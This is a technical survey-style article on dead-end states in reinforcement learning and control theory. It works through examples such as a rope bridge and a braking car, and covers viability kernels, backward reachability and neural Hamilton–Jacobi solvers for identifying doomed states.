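# Dead-end states in reinforcement learning and how they are found

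## What a dead-end state is

In reinforcement learning, a dead-end is a state in which the agent has not yet failed but will fail whatever it does. For example, a car may be moving so fast and so close to a pedestrian that braking can no longer prevent a collision. This example comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022), which calls the state "irrecoverable" and points to a similar definition from 2008. The name "dead-end" for this idea goes back to *Dead-ends and Secure Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Sharma and colleagues, 2019). That paper is about learning by trial and error, where an agent can spend much of its training in such states.

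### States, policies and values

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from rewards. The usual model of the agent's surroundings is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a function T(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a numerical reward for each transition. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(s, a) of choosing action a in state s. Following a policy produces a trajectory, a sequence of states, actions and rewards that either continues forever or ends in a terminal state.

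The return is the sum of the rewards still to come:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that arrive late. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps later counts for about 37% of its value, while at γ = 1 it counts in full.

A value function gives the expected return. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return of taking a in s and following π afterwards, and V^π(s) is the average of Q^π(s, a) over the actions that π chooses in s. A star marks the best that any policy can achieve, so V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over all actions a. The Bellman equation ties these values to the values one step later:

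Q\*(s, a) = Σ_{s′} T(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ max_{a′} Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Q-learning is a way to estimate Q\* without knowing T. After each step from s to s′ with reward r, the algorithm moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards a new target:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The target uses the best next action rather than the one the agent took, so the data can come from any policy, including decisions a doctor made years ago. However, the estimates are guaranteed to converge to Q\* only if every action in every state keeps appearing in the data.

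### The bridge

A walker crossing a rope bridge is an example small enough to check by hand. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, also use a bridge game in their patent application, *Secure Exploration For Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The example below is simpler, with six places and two endings.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| S (start) | go | B |
| | jump | B with 0.5, D1 with 0.5 |
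| B (on the bridge) | walk | H with 0.9, C with 0.1 |
| | run | H with 0.6, D1 with 0.4 |
| C (clinging to the edge) | climb | B with 0.5, D1 with 0.5 |
| | wait | D1 |
| H (at the handrail) | any | goal |
| D1 (falling) | any | D2 |
| D2 (still falling) | any | failure |

Goal and failure states are both terminal. A failure state has a bad outcome, and the agent receives a signal on entering it, for example that the game is over or the robot has hit the floor. A dead-end is a non-terminal state from which failure occurs with probability 1 under every policy. All the dead-ends form the dead-end region, and a path through that region is a dead-end trajectory. In the bridge example, the region consists of D1 and D2.

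Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, added a counterpart, the rescue state, from which some policy reaches a good outcome with probability 1. H is one. A rescue state requires only one policy to succeed, whereas a dead-end requires every policy to fail. H would therefore still be a rescue state if it had a second action, "turn back", leading to B, even though a walker who took that action could miss the good outcome.

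S, B and C are neither dead-ends nor rescue states. From B, running leads to D1 with probability 0.4. Walking leads to C with probability 0.1, and from there even the better action, climbing, ends in D1 half the time. B is therefore not a rescue state, because every policy from it has a failure risk of at least 0.05. It is not a dead-end either, because both of its actions probably lead to H. S is no safer than B, because the only ways out of it lead to B or D1.

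A walker who always waits at C is certain to fall, but one who climbs has a chance. *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024) uses separate terms for a state that is a dead-end for one policy, which never reaches the goal from there, and a state that is a dead-end for all policies. The distinction matters a good deal when the only evidence is a set of records. If everyone who reached C waited, the records would show only deaths after C, just as they would for a true dead-end.

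### Why the agent never gets out

Every non-terminal successor of a dead-end is itself a dead-end. Suppose that s is a dead-end and that action a leads from s to a non-terminal state s′ with probability p > 0. If s′ were not a dead-end, some policy would avoid failure from s′ with probability q > 0. An agent that took a in s and then followed that policy would avoid failure from s with probability at least pq, which is impossible because s is a dead-end. (If the policy prescribes a different action in s, changing it to a does not lower the probability of avoiding failure from s′, because any run that returned to s would have failed anyway.) The same argument shows that no action in a dead-end can lead to the goal.

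In the 2021 paper, Fatemi and colleagues use value functions to prove this and its converse, that a state is a dead-end if every action in it leads only to dead-ends or failure.

### Why nobody notices the entry

The agent receives the failure signal when it fails, not when it enters the dead-end region. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri give the example of a video game in which the character falls off a bridge and an animation of random length plays before the life is lost. During the animation, the agent keeps receiving states and choosing actions. On the small bridge, a walker who jumps from S and lands in D1 receives the signal two steps later, on leaving D2. A learner that looked only at the last action before failure would attribute the failure to the action in D2, where no choice could have prevented it, instead of to the jump.

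The delay can be much longer than two steps. In Life-Gate, a grid world from the 2021 paper by Fatemi and colleagues, the agent looks for a "life gate" and sees only its own coordinates. In the dead-end area, whichever action it picks, the agent moves one cell to the right, towards a "death gate", with probability 0.7 and stays in place with probability 0.3. An agent ten cells from the death gate takes about 14 steps on average to reach it, with no upper limit on the number of steps.

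Formal treatments differ on whether failure must follow within a bounded number of steps. Van Seijen and Fatemi Booshehri's definition requires such a bound, which may be random. Strictly speaking, Life-Gate violates this requirement. Thomas and colleagues need a bound for their safety guarantee. They work with deterministic transitions and assume a fixed horizon within which every irrecoverable state leads to a violation, so that an agent with a good enough model can look that far ahead and steer away. This assumption is reasonable for the car, because its stopping time sets the limit, but much less obviously so for a disease. The 2021 definition has no such bound, and the proof above does not need one.

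A dead-end state may not look alarming either. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, a set of simulated robot tasks, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) discuss detectors that learn to tell whether two successive states are in the right order in time. The idea is that steps that only ever run one way are hard to undo. Such a detector fails on an object that has fallen off the table and come to rest, because each state is the same as the one before and the pair looks identical in both directions. The same is true of an object resting harmlessly within reach. The benchmark's own labels come from saving the simulator's state and searching for a way back from it. This is a far better test, although a search that finds no way back is strong evidence of a dead end rather than proof.

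### No way back, no way to the goal, no way to avoid failure

Fallen objects are an example of irreversibility, which people often confuse with dead ends. For Shaik and Venkataraman, a state is irreversible if no sequence of actions returns the system to its starting conditions. Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, ask instead whether an agent can undo the effects of a single action. An action is weakly reversible if some course of events leads back from each outcome, and strongly reversible if a policy guarantees the return. They also consider the cost of returning. In their example, a shopping program can easily undo putting an item in the cart, while undoing a placed order may require an expensive return of the goods. The customer wanted to place the order, so an action that is hard to undo can still achieve the goal.

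The walker cannot undo crossing the bridge, since no action leads from B back to S or from H back to B, yet reaching H is the best possible outcome. Under the return-to-start test, every place except S is irreversible, including both H and D1, so the test does not distinguish success from disaster here. Treating all irreversible states as bad still makes sense for agents that must practise a task repeatedly with little human help, because a robot that cannot get back to the start cannot practise again, however well its last attempt went. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a method for such agents that penalises every irreversible state.

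A step that enters the dead-end region from outside is always irreversible, because all successors of a dead end are dead ends. However, an irreversible step need not lead to a dead end. In *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works*, a study of 30 benchmark problems for automated planning, Hoffmann (2011) calls a state space "harmless" if some steps have no reverse but the goal can still be reached from every state. One of his problems, a lift whose passengers get on and off by themselves, is harmless in its simple form, but rules about the direction of travel or about who may visit which floor can create dead ends.

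Hoffmann's use of "dead end" differs slightly from the definition above. In AI planning, the term usually means a state from which the goal cannot be reached. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a dead end as a state whose highest achievable probability of reaching the goal is 0, and ask what a planner should optimise when such states exist. *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) gives an example from Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A box in a corner can never be moved again, so if that corner is not a marked square, the puzzle cannot be solved. This triggers no failure, though, and the player can keep moving indefinitely.

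Suppose the bridge also has a ledge, L, where every action leads back to L. A walker on the ledge can never reach the goal, so L is a dead end in the planning sense. But the walker never falls either, so L is not a dead end in the sense of certain failure. Fatemi and colleagues (2021) exclude states like L by assuming that every state has at least one trajectory to a terminal state.

Assuming that a trajectory to a terminal state exists is not enough to make the two meanings coincide. If the ledge, L, also had an action "let go" that led to D1, such a trajectory would exist and the goal would still be out of reach. But L would still not be a dead-end, because a walker could avoid failure by staying put forever. The two meanings coincide if every policy reaches a terminal state with probability 1, because missing the goal and failing are then the same event. The original bridge satisfies this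 stronger condition because its only loop runs from B to C and back, and no walker can stay in that loop forever. A time limit that counts as failure also makes the two meanings coincide, provided the state includes the time left.

A third usage is broader than both. In fully observable non-deterministic planning, where an action has several possible outcomes without stated probabilities, a state can count as a dead-end if no plan guarantees reaching the goal. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) finds these states by repeatedly discarding every action that might lead to a known dead-end and adding every state left without a path to the goal. In the original bridge example, D1 and D2 are the first dead-ends. This rules out "jump", "run", "climb" and "wait", so C has no action left and becomes a dead-end too. "Walk" might lead to C,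 so it is also ruled out, which makes B a dead-end, and then S. H is the only state that is not a dead-end. By this standard, a walker with an excellent chance of crossing is in a dead-end because the crossing is not certain.

In safe reinforcement learning, the term for a state from which failure is certain varies. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses "unrecoverable" and "dead end" for a state from which no future actions can prevent a safety violation. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, call such a state irrecoverable, and call a state viable if some policy keeps the system safe from there forever. Control theorists had long studied the set of all viable states, called the viability kernel.

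## Dead-end regions as viability kernels and backward reachable sets

The viability kernel goes back to the mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011), a paper on fisheries, takes its definition from his 1991 work. The concept concerns whether a system can be kept within given limits forever, such as a fish stock above a minimum size.

Take a system that moves in steps by a fixed rule, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), where x_t is the state at step t and u_t is the control, the control theorists' word for an action. Chance plays no part. If K is the set of allowed states, the viability kernel of K is

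Viab(K) = { x₀ in K : some sequence of controls u₀, u₁, u₂, … keeps x_t in K for every t ≥ 0 }

Let K contain every state except the failure states, and suppose the system stays at the goal once it gets there. From a state in K but outside the kernel, every sequence of controls eventually leads to failure. Any policy, even a random one, produces one of these sequences, so it fails with probability 1 and the state is a dead-end. From a state inside the kernel, some control leads to another state inside the kernel, because a path that stays in K forever still does so after its first step. A policy that always picks such a control never fails. In a deterministic system, the dead-end region is therefore exactly the part of K outside Viab(K).

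In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) call everything outside the viability kernel, including the failure states, the "unviability kernel". They point out that a system can stay in the viability kernel indefinitely but fails within a finite time once it leaves.

If the number of states is finite, that time has a fixed limit. A path through the dead-end region cannot visit the same state twice, because a system that could return to a state could repeat the loop forever and never fail. Failure therefore comes within as many steps as the region has states. *The method of characteristics revisited* gives a similar result for continuous systems without controls. If K is closed and bounded and its kernel is empty, there is a finite limit on how long any path can remain in K. A finite deterministic model therefore guarantees the bounded horizon that Thomas and colleagues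 had to assume. In Life-Gate, the time to failure has no fixed limit only because the moves are random.

The kernel is defined by avoiding failure, not by reaching the goal, so it includes the ledge L even though a planner would call L a dead end. For goals, *From lakes and glades to viability algorithms* (2017) also defines the capture basin, the set of states from which some control reaches a given target. In a deterministic system, the planner's dead ends are the states outside the goal's capture basin.

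### Some control or every control

Engineers often check whether a system is safe by working backwards from its failure states. A backward reachable set contains the states from which the system can, or in a stricter definition must, reach a given target. Mitchell (2007), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, calls the set maximal if it contains every state from which some control leads to the target, and minimal if it contains only the states from which every control does.

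Suppose the target is a wall. A car a kilometre away belongs to the maximal set because the driver could choose to drive into the wall, but membership doesn't mean the car is in danger. The dead-ends are the states in the minimal set, which Mitchell describes in slides from the same year as "doomed to become unsafe". When failure is the target and there is no time limit, the minimal set is the complement of the viability kernel, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) states. The maximal set is useful when the target is a goal, in which case it is the capture basin.

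In Mitchell's example, a point moves to the right at speed 1 while the controller chooses its vertical speed, anywhere from −1 to 1. An obstacle extends from height −2 to height 2. A point that starts at height h and distance D from the obstacle can change its height by at most D before it arrives, so it cannot avoid the obstacle if |h| + D is less than 2. These dead-end states form a triangle that extends 2 units in front of the obstacle. If the obstacle is twice as tall, the triangle extends 4 units. Mitchell's starting positions are between 3 and 5 units away, so the point can always avoid the small obstacle but not always the large one.

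Mitchell also distinguishes a "reach set", the states that lead to the target at exactly time t, from a "reach tube", the states that lead there at any time up to t. For example, suppose a boat is drifting towards a weir 100 metres away, and its crew can only vary its speed between 1 and 2 metres per second. The boat will go over the weir after 50 to 100 seconds whatever the crew does, so it is in the minimal tube for t = 100. But the time it reaches the weir depends on the speed the crew chooses, so at no single time is it there under every choice. If the model lets the boat carry on downstream afterwards, the boat is in none of the minimal reach sets, and someone who checked only those would conclude that it was safe.

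Mitchell proves that some control can keep the system safe up to time t from a given starting state if and only if that state is outside the minimal backward tube. The backward set and tube are the same when failure is terminal, as it is in the MDPs used for dead-ends, because a system that fails before t is still in the failure state at t.

Mitchell shows that we cannot tell whether a safe control exists by working forwards from the starting states to find the states a system is forced to reach. Suppose a car without brakes comes to a fork where both roads end at a cliff. The driver can avoid either cliff by taking the other road, so the car is not forced to reach any particular cliff, even though it will go over one of them.

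### Inevitable collisions

Roboticists call a dead-end an inevitable collision state. Fraichard and Asama, in *Inevitable collision states*, define it as a state from which the robot eventually hits an obstacle whatever trajectory it follows. The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move. Lawitzky, Nicklas and colleagues (2014), in *Determining states of inevitable collision using reachability analysis*, later computed these states using backward reachability, by growing the obstacles in the state space.

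LaValle, in *The region of inevitable collision*, gives the example of a vehicle travelling at 100 km/h that is 2 metres from a large wall. The region extends beyond the obstacles because of momentum, so for a robot that can stop instantly, it contains only the obstacles. The region can also have quite a different shape from the obstacles. If a small plane flies into a cave where it can neither turn round nor avoid the walls for long, the region includes every state inside the cave and every state from which the plane can no longer avoid entering it.

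LaValle distinguishes being trapped from being doomed to collide. A car that cannot back out of a blind alley is trapped and will never reach its destination, but it is not in an inevitable collision state because it can stop and stay where it is.

### The braking car

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates dead-ends with a braking car, an example simple enough to solve completely.

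A car is at distance d from a wall and moving towards it at speed v. The driver can brake with a deceleration of at most b, and a collision means reaching the wall at any speed above zero. Under full braking the car stops after a time v/b, having travelled

v(v/b) − ½b(v/b)² = v²/(2b)

If d is at least v²/(2b), the driver can stop in time. To see that the car is doomed whenever d is smaller, consider the margin

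m = d − v²/(2b)

When the driver brakes with deceleration a, the distance d falls at rate v and the speed v falls at rate a, so the margin changes at rate −v(1 − a/b). Since a cannot exceed b, this rate is never positive. Full braking keeps the margin constant and gentler braking lowers it, so a negative margin stays negative. A car with a negative margin cannot stop short of the wall, because its margin on stopping would equal d, which is not negative. Its speed never drops below √(2b|m|), where m is its initial margin, so it reaches the wall in a finite time.

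At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and a maximum deceleration of 8 m/s², the boundary is 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres from the wall. A car 24 metres away that brakes as hard as it can hits the wall two seconds later, at 4 m/s. It is in a dead-end for those two seconds, even though it is undamaged and slowing down.

| Speed | Boundary at b = 8 m/s² | Boundary at b = 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
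| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |
| 40 m/s | 100 m | 200 m |

Doubling the speed makes the region four times as deep, and halving the deceleration makes it twice as deep. At 100 km/h, LaValle's vehicle would have needed about 48 metres to stop if it braked at 8 m/s².

A car's maximum deceleration depends on the road as well as the brakes. *Preliminary Solutions for Autonomous Mobile Robot Docking* (2017) sets the maximum deceleration of a wheeled robot at μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the ground and g is gravitational acceleration. A deceleration of 8 m/s² requires a μ of about 0.82. Halving μ moves the boundary at 20 m/s from 25 to 50 metres. If the road surface can vary, the state has to include it, because a car travelling at that speed 40 metres from the wall is in the viability kernel on the first surface but in a dead-end on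 the second.

A driver who never brakes harder than 4 m/s² would also crash from 40 metres on the good road, but that is a failure of the policy, because harder braking would have stopped the car. Zhang and colleagues make this point about learned estimates of danger. An estimate based on a poor policy puts the boundary too far from the wall, while their "optimal boundary" marks exactly the dead-ends.

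### Where chance breaks the correspondence

In a deterministic system, the lowest achievable probability of failure from a state is either 0 or 1. With random transitions, it can also lie anywhere in between. A state with an intermediate value is outside the kernel, because no policy is sure to avoid failure, but it is not a dead-end, because some policy might avoid it.

The bridge example has three such states, S, B and C. Let p_B and p_C be the lowest achievable probabilities of failure from B and C. Walking is the best action in B and climbing is the best in C, so

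p_B = 0.1 p_C and p_C = 0.5 + 0.5 p_B

which gives p_B = 1/19, about 5%, and p_C = 10/19, about 53%. S has the same risk as B.

Proofs about dead-ends often assume that this problem does not arise. Zhang and colleagues define a safe state as any state that is neither a failure nor a dead-end, and prove that the lowest achievable expected cost of failure in a safe state is 0. They say that the proof ignores uncertainty. This matters for B, which is safe under their definition but has a risk of 1/19 under the best possible policy.

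### An opponent instead of chance

Control theorists often treat uncertainty as an opponent. They assume that a disturbance, such as wind or a change in the road, can take any value within known limits, and ask what the controller can guarantee in the worst case. In the bridge example, the opponent would choose among the possible outcomes of each action, leaving only H and the goal in the kernel, as in planning without probabilities.

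*Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* (Wetzlinger and Althoff, 2023) describes backward reachability as a two-player game between control and disturbance. A hostile disturbance enlarges the set of states that cannot avoid failure, which shrinks the viability kernel. It also shrinks the set of states from which the controller can guarantee reaching a goal.

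Suppose that patches of poor road can reduce the car's maximum deceleration from 8 m/s² to as little as 6 m/s². In the worst case, the boundary at 20 m/s moves from 25 metres to 33.3. A car 30 metres away is outside the worst-case kernel but will stop in time if the road is good. A car less than 25 metres away cannot stop in time even on good road.

When the set of unsafe states cannot be computed exactly, Wetzlinger and Althoff overestimate it so that it includes every unsafe state. This is sensible for a robot that must avoid danger. But the overestimate can also include states that still had a way out, so it would be unsuitable for claiming that a particular patient was beyond help.

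### Stochastic viability

*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (Doyen and De Lara, 2010) defines the stochastic viability kernel for a chosen probability β as the set of states from which some policy keeps the system within its limits, up to a final time T, with probability at least β. At β = 1 this is essentially the worst-case kernel, and if there is no uncertainty it is Aubin's kernel. In a random system, the policy has to choose each control according to where the last step led, whereas in a deterministic system a list of controls drawn up in advance works just as well.

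For the bridge, with T far enough away that every walker has either fallen or reached the goal, the kernels are as follows.

| State | Highest probability of avoiding failure | In the kernel at β = 1 | β = 0.9 | β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| S, B | 18/19, about 0.95 | no | yes | yes |
| C | 9/19, about 0.47 | no | no | yes |
| D1, D2 | 0 | no | no | no |

The worst-case kernel is the set at β = 1. Lowering β adds states to the set, and the dead-ends are the states that stay outside it for every β above 0, as D1 and D2 do.

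In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues developed a similar measure for robots moving among pedestrians. A robot that had to rule out every possible collision in a crowd would spend much of its time standing still. They therefore score each state by the lowest collision probability the robot can achieve, and show that the score is 1 exactly when the state is an inevitable collision state. The score is a lower bound because it counts only the pedestrian most likely to be hit in each time interval. Their program also tries only a limited number of braking manoeuvres. When the obstacles' movements are known, finding one manoeuvre that works proves that a collision is avoidable, but if every manoeuvre tried fails, the collision may still be avoidable.

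If the final time T is too short, a dead-end can count as safe. Over a single step, even D1 is safe, because a walker there only moves to D2. In Life-Gate, no finite T is long enough to fully identify every dead-end, because an agent in the dead-end area always has some chance of not having reached the death gate by T. That chance approaches 0 as T grows.

A long horizon creates the opposite difficulty when small risks recur. In an example by Doyen and De Lara, a number has to stay between −1 and 1. At each step the controller must add or subtract 1, and a random shock then adds 1 with probability 1%, subtracts 1 with probability 1%, or does nothing. From 1 or −1, the controller can move safely back towards 0. From 0, either move carries a 1% chance that a shock in the same direction pushes the number out of range.

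Doyen and De Lara give the best chance of surviving 40 steps from 0 as about 67%, but for the system they describe it is about 82%. Their formula usually keeps the number at 0 when there is no shock. In the system as described, the controller has to move the number by 1, so it is at risk only about every other step.

The average time to failure from 0 is 200 steps under the best policy, and over an unlimited time failure is certain under every policy. By the strict definition, all three allowed values are therefore dead-ends, including 1 and −1, where the next step carries no risk. The bridge example avoids this only because a walker who reaches H is permanently safe. In a task with no such state and no end, every state may be certain to fail eventually, and states can then be distinguished only by using a time limit or a probability level.

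## Computing a dead-end region from a known model

If a model lists every state, action and possible transition, a computer can find the dead-ends exactly by working backwards from the goal. The search starts with a set containing only the goal and repeatedly adds every state in which some action has a chance of leading into the set, until there are no more to add. Any state still outside the set has no path to the goal. If every policy eventually reaches a terminal state, as on the bridge, the non-terminal states outside the set are the dead-ends.

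The search depends on which transitions are possible, but not on how probable they are. Reducing the chance of climbing from C back to B from one in two to one in a million would not make C a dead-end, but reducing it to zero would. The search also takes little computation, because it has to examine each transition only once.

The viability iteration instead starts with every state except the failure states. It repeatedly deletes each state in which no action is guaranteed to keep the agent inside the set. The remaining states form the worst-case kernel. The two procedures run as follows on the bridge.

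| Round | Backward search adds | Viability iteration deletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | D2 |
| 2 | B | D1 |
| 3 | S, C | C |
| 4 | nothing | B |
| 5 | | S |
| Result | D1 and D2 stay outside | H and the goal remain |

The search correctly identifies D1 and D2 as dead-ends. The iteration deletes them too, but it also deletes B, where the walker's risk of falling is only about 5%. The states it deletes are a reliable list of dead-ends only when transitions are deterministic.

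The iteration is still useful in a random model where the agent can linger forever, as on the ledge L. A search from the goal alone would wrongly count L as a dead-end, so the viability iteration should run first, followed by a backward search from every state it keeps. In a finite model, the non-terminal states that this search does not reach are exactly the dead-ends. If the agent has a path to the kernel, it has some chance of getting there and can then stay safe forever. Otherwise, it is always in a state that the iteration deleted, where it has at least some fixed chance of failing within as many steps as the model has states, whatever it does. The agent faces this chance again and again until it fails, so failure is eventually certain.

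In Doyen and De Lara's example, the iteration deletes 0 first and then 1 and −1. This leaves no values to search from, which confirms that all three are dead-ends.

### Grids and the Hamilton–Jacobi value function

Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a computer cannot list them all. In 1994 Patrick Saint-Pierre published an algorithm that lays a grid over the state space and runs the viability iteration on the grid points. A control rarely leads from one grid point exactly to another, so the algorithm counts any grid point close enough to the true destination as reached. With a suitable tolerance, it never deletes a viable point, though it may keep some doomed ones, and the result approaches the true viability kernel as the grid gets finer.

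Hamilton–Jacobi reachability gives each state a number instead of a yes or no. It starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. For a deterministic system that moves from s to f(s, a) under action a, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write the value function as

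V(s) = min { ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

V(s) is the largest margin the system can maintain from state s onward. If V(s) is negative, the system will fail whatever it does.

For the braking car, let ℓ be the distance d to the wall, which becomes negative if we imagine the car driving through it. Under full braking, the distance is smallest when the car stops, at d − v²/(2b), so V equals the margin m from the earlier calculation. For the car 24 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, with b = 8 m/s², ℓ is 24 but V is −1. The negative V shows that the car can't avoid hitting the wall, which can't be determined from the distance alone.

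In continuous time, the equation becomes a partial differential equation. Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, give it for a controller u who faces a hostile disturbance w up to a final time T:

min { ∂V/∂t + H(x, t), ℓ(x) − V(x, t) } = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x)

H(x, t) = max_u min_w ∇V(x, t) · f(x, u, w)

Here f is the rate at which the state x changes, and H is the fastest rate at which the controller can raise V by moving the state, against the worst disturbance. The car has no disturbance, and under deceleration a its motion changes V at the rate −v(1 − a/b) calculated earlier, which is highest at full braking, where it is 0. When there is a disturbance, a negative V means that an opponent who chose the disturbance could force a failure by time T. If the disturbance is random instead, the state may not be a dead-end.

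The usual way to solve this equation is on a grid, but the computation and memory required grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points along each dimension, the car's two-dimensional grid has 10,000 cells. A six-dimensional grid has 10¹², which would take 8 terabytes to store at eight bytes per cell. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five dimensions. Attempts at seven dimensions used a very coarse grid, and numerical errors built up quickly.

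### Training a network on the safety equation

A neural network can represent V without a grid, and one way to train it resembles Q-learning. The equation for V(s) above is unsuitable for this training because it has more than one solution. If c is lower than every possible margin, setting V to c in every state marks every state as doomed but still satisfies the equation, since the minimum of ℓ(s) and c is always c.

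Fisac and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by adding a discount factor, as *λ-Reachability* (2026) recounts. In the notation used here, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min { ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

One can think of γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. The equation has exactly one solution for any γ below 1, and that solution approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1.

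Discounting also gives less weight to distant failures, so it can miss dead-ends. If ℓ is −1 in failure states and +1 everywhere else, a dead-end from which failure always comes after exactly k steps has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, D2 on the bridge has a value of −0.98 and D1 a value of −0.96, so both have the right sign. But the value is positive from k = 69 onwards, so a state that is certain to fail in 69 steps would count as safe. At γ = 0.9, this happens from k = 7. Discounting never makes a safe state look like a dead-end, because it mixes in the present margin, which is never smaller than the true V.

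*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes another discounted equation, designed not to move the boundary where V changes sign. Its results in numerical experiments agree closely with Hamilton–Jacobi solutions.

Bansal and Tomlin's method, DeepReach, trains a network directly on the differential equation. The network takes a state and a time and outputs V. The training program measures how far the output is from satisfying the equation at randomly chosen points, and adjusts the network to reduce this error, called the residual. It needs no examples of correct values. Training begins at the final time, where V must equal ℓ, and gradually extends to earlier times. The equation involves the slopes of V as well as V itself, so the network is built from sine functions, which represent slopes well. Networks built from three more commonly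 used functions had errors about ten times as large.

Bansal and Tomlin tested the method on a pursuit between two vehicles with equal, constant speeds and limited turning rates. In relative coordinates this problem has three dimensions, and the boundary of the unsafe region is known almost exactly. After 16 hours of training on one graphics processor, the network's unsafe region had a volume error of 0.43%. Describing each vehicle separately doubles the dimensions to six, but training took only an hour longer and the result was about as accurate.

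With two evaders and one pursuer, the problem has nine dimensions, and training took 20 hours. The usual shortcut is to analyse the vehicles in pairs and combine the unsafe regions. DeepReach found further unsafe states, in which an evader can escape the pursuer only by colliding with the other evader. In simulations from one such state, the two evaders collided. No grid solution exists to check the whole region, and Bansal and Tomlin say that the network's inevitable errors make a safety guarantee difficult. All these tests used a fixed time horizon, such as one second, so a state that is certain to fail later can still count as safe.

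### Checking the learned boundary

Even when the average error is small, a particular state near the boundary may be on the wrong side. Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConDR* that DeepReach penalises positive and negative residuals equally, although a positive residual pushes V up and can make a doomed state look safe, while a negative one can make a safe state look doomed. ConDR pushes the residual below zero by a small amount ε and prevents the trivial solution of marking every state as unsafe. They prove that the exact solution of the shifted equation never marks an unsafe state as safe, and that with time τ remaining it is at most ετ below the true value. The proof does not cover the trained network, which only approximates that solution.

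In the six-dimensional pursuit problem, DeepReach marked 1.23% of the unsafe states as safe, and ConDR marked 0.06%. ConDR marked more of the safe states as unsafe, 0.65% compared with 0.32% for DeepReach. Givens and colleagues then used each network as a safety filter, which lets the vehicle follow its normal controller until V reaches zero and then takes over. They started the vehicle from states that a grid solution had shown to be safe, against a pursuer trained to cause collisions. The vehicle still collided in 7.8% of runs with ConDR and 9.8% with DeepReach. A network can therefore give a fairly accurate boundary and still produce a controller that fails to avoid a collision when avoiding it is possible.

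For systems too large for a grid, Givens and colleagues measured the residual at 200,000 random points. From these they calculated a bound that, with 99.9% confidence, holds for 99% of points drawn in the same way. A guarantee would require a bound that holds everywhere, and the remaining 1% could lie along the boundary of the dead-end region. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a similar statistical method to bound the probability that a state marked safe is unsafe. That is useful for a robot, but it does not bound how many of the states marked doomed are ones from which failure is still avoidable.

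*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to prove a bound on the network's error. A solver searches the whole continuous domain for a point where the residual exceeds a chosen limit. If it finds one, the network is trained further near that point. If the solver proves that no such point exists, the network's value is within a known distance ε of the true V everywhere. When the target is failure, a state with a value below −ε is then proven unsafe, a state with a value above ε is proven safe, and anything in between is undecided.

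Their worked example has the same dynamics as the braking car, position and speed under a controlled acceleration, but it computes the states reachable from a starting region instead of dead-ends. The network had only 16 neurons. The solver certified ε = 0.3 in about 23 minutes and, after more training, ε = 0.243 in about 92 minutes. At 0.2187 it found a counterexample, and further training did not reduce the error to that level. The true value at the centre of the starting region is −0.5, so the undecided band is wide even for this small problem. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network.

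### Reachability in a learned model

All these methods need equations of motion and a formula for failure, which are hard to write down for a robot lifting an open bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues replace the equations with a world model, a network trained on recorded images and actions. It compresses each image into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, supplies the margin ℓ. They then solve the discounted safety equation using imagined sequences of latent states, without having to cause more real failures.

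Nakamura and colleagues first tried this on a simulated car that moved at constant speed and had to steer round an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve on a grid. They trained the world model on 2,000 recorded drives with random steering. The resulting V had the correct sign in 97.6% of states. They report an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 0.984, close to the 0.987 of a network given the car's true position. Those scores treat safe states as the ones to detect. The F1 score for detecting doomed states, recalculated from their figures, is about 0.95. The method missed only about 1% of the doomed states, but about 9% of the states it marked as doomed still had a way out.

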